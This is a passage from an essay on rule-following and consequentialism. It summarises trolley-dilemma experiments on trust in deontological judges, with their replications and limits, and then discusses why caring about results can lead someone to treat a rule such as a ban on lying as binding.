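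This makes the rule-consequentialist's worry about exceptions precise, and it supports the claim that a rigid rule has good results, but only where trust is fragile. Where both norms would work, the flexible one leaves people better off in the common project. Lie-Panis and colleagues also suggest that people may insist on a rule without exceptions because they sense that this most reliably keeps others cooperating, not because they think the rule is right in itself. If so, some people who sound like deontologists follow rules for the sake of their results.

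### Whom people trust

If rigid rules make people easier to trust, those who refuse to weigh consequences should be popular partners. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested this in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, using the case of pushing a man into a trolley's path to save five workers. Participants read the verdicts of two other people, one who approved of pushing him because "it is better to save five lives rather than one" and one who disapproved because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences".

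In the first study, 195 Americans rated both people for morality and trustworthiness. They rated the one who refused the sacrifice higher on both, by slightly more than one standard deviation, which is large by the standards of psychology research. In the next study, 219 participants also played a hypothetical trust game. They could send each person up to $0.30, knowing that the experimenters would multiply it and that the recipient could return any amount.

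| | Refused the sacrifice | Approved of the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money participants sent | 63% | 40% |
| Share they expected to get back | 43% | 24% |
| Share of participants who preferred this partner | 80% | 20% |

Agreement doesn't seem to fully explain why participants trusted the person who refused the sacrifice. Although 73% of participants opposed it themselves, those who approved of it sent similar amounts to both people and expected more back from the one who had refused. Everett and colleagues ran five studies, including a trust game with real money, and concluded that people generally prefer partners who make deontological judgements.

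*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one replication attempt, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and classes it as successful. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) describe the earlier evidence as consistent but, as their title indicates, argue that the preference for deontologists has exceptions.

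The experiments measure how people react to someone's stated opinion. They don't show that people who refuse the sacrifice return more money. Nor do they establish the explanation Everett and colleagues favour, that humans acquired deontological intuitions because people who had them were preferred as partners. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Daniel Kahneman asked Molly Crockett whether people like deontology or merely trustworthiness. She answered that we can't see inside other people's heads, so we infer how far to trust them from the judgements they make. On that view, people value a deontological judgement as a sign of trustworthiness.

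A sign of this kind gives a goal-directed agent a reason to sound like a deontologist. But if Mara's customers learned that she refused to lie only because refusing was good for business, they would trust her less, because they would expect her to lie whenever she could do so unnoticed. She would do best if she really held the ban on lying as binding and others could tell. So caring about results can give someone a reason to become a person who no longer decides this matter by results. This is the most direct route from following a rule for its results to holding it as binding in itself, but it works only if Mara can change her own attitudes or already has this one through upbringing or evolution.

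Groups don't always move toward fixed rules. Anita Keshmirian and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who discussed moral dilemmas in groups of four or five were more willing to accept harming one person to benefit many than when they judged alone, before or after the discussion. They suggested that sharing a decision makes it less stressful to break a norm. This is evidence against the idea that discussion itself makes a group more deontological. It doesn't contradict the models of enforcement and trust. In those models, a rule lasts because of how people expect others to respond over time, whereas nobody in the experiment had to live with the group's verdict. But a hospital committee that debated every case afresh might be more willing to take the organs than its members would be alone. Members who foresaw this would have a reason to put the ban in the constitution before the first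 patient arrived.
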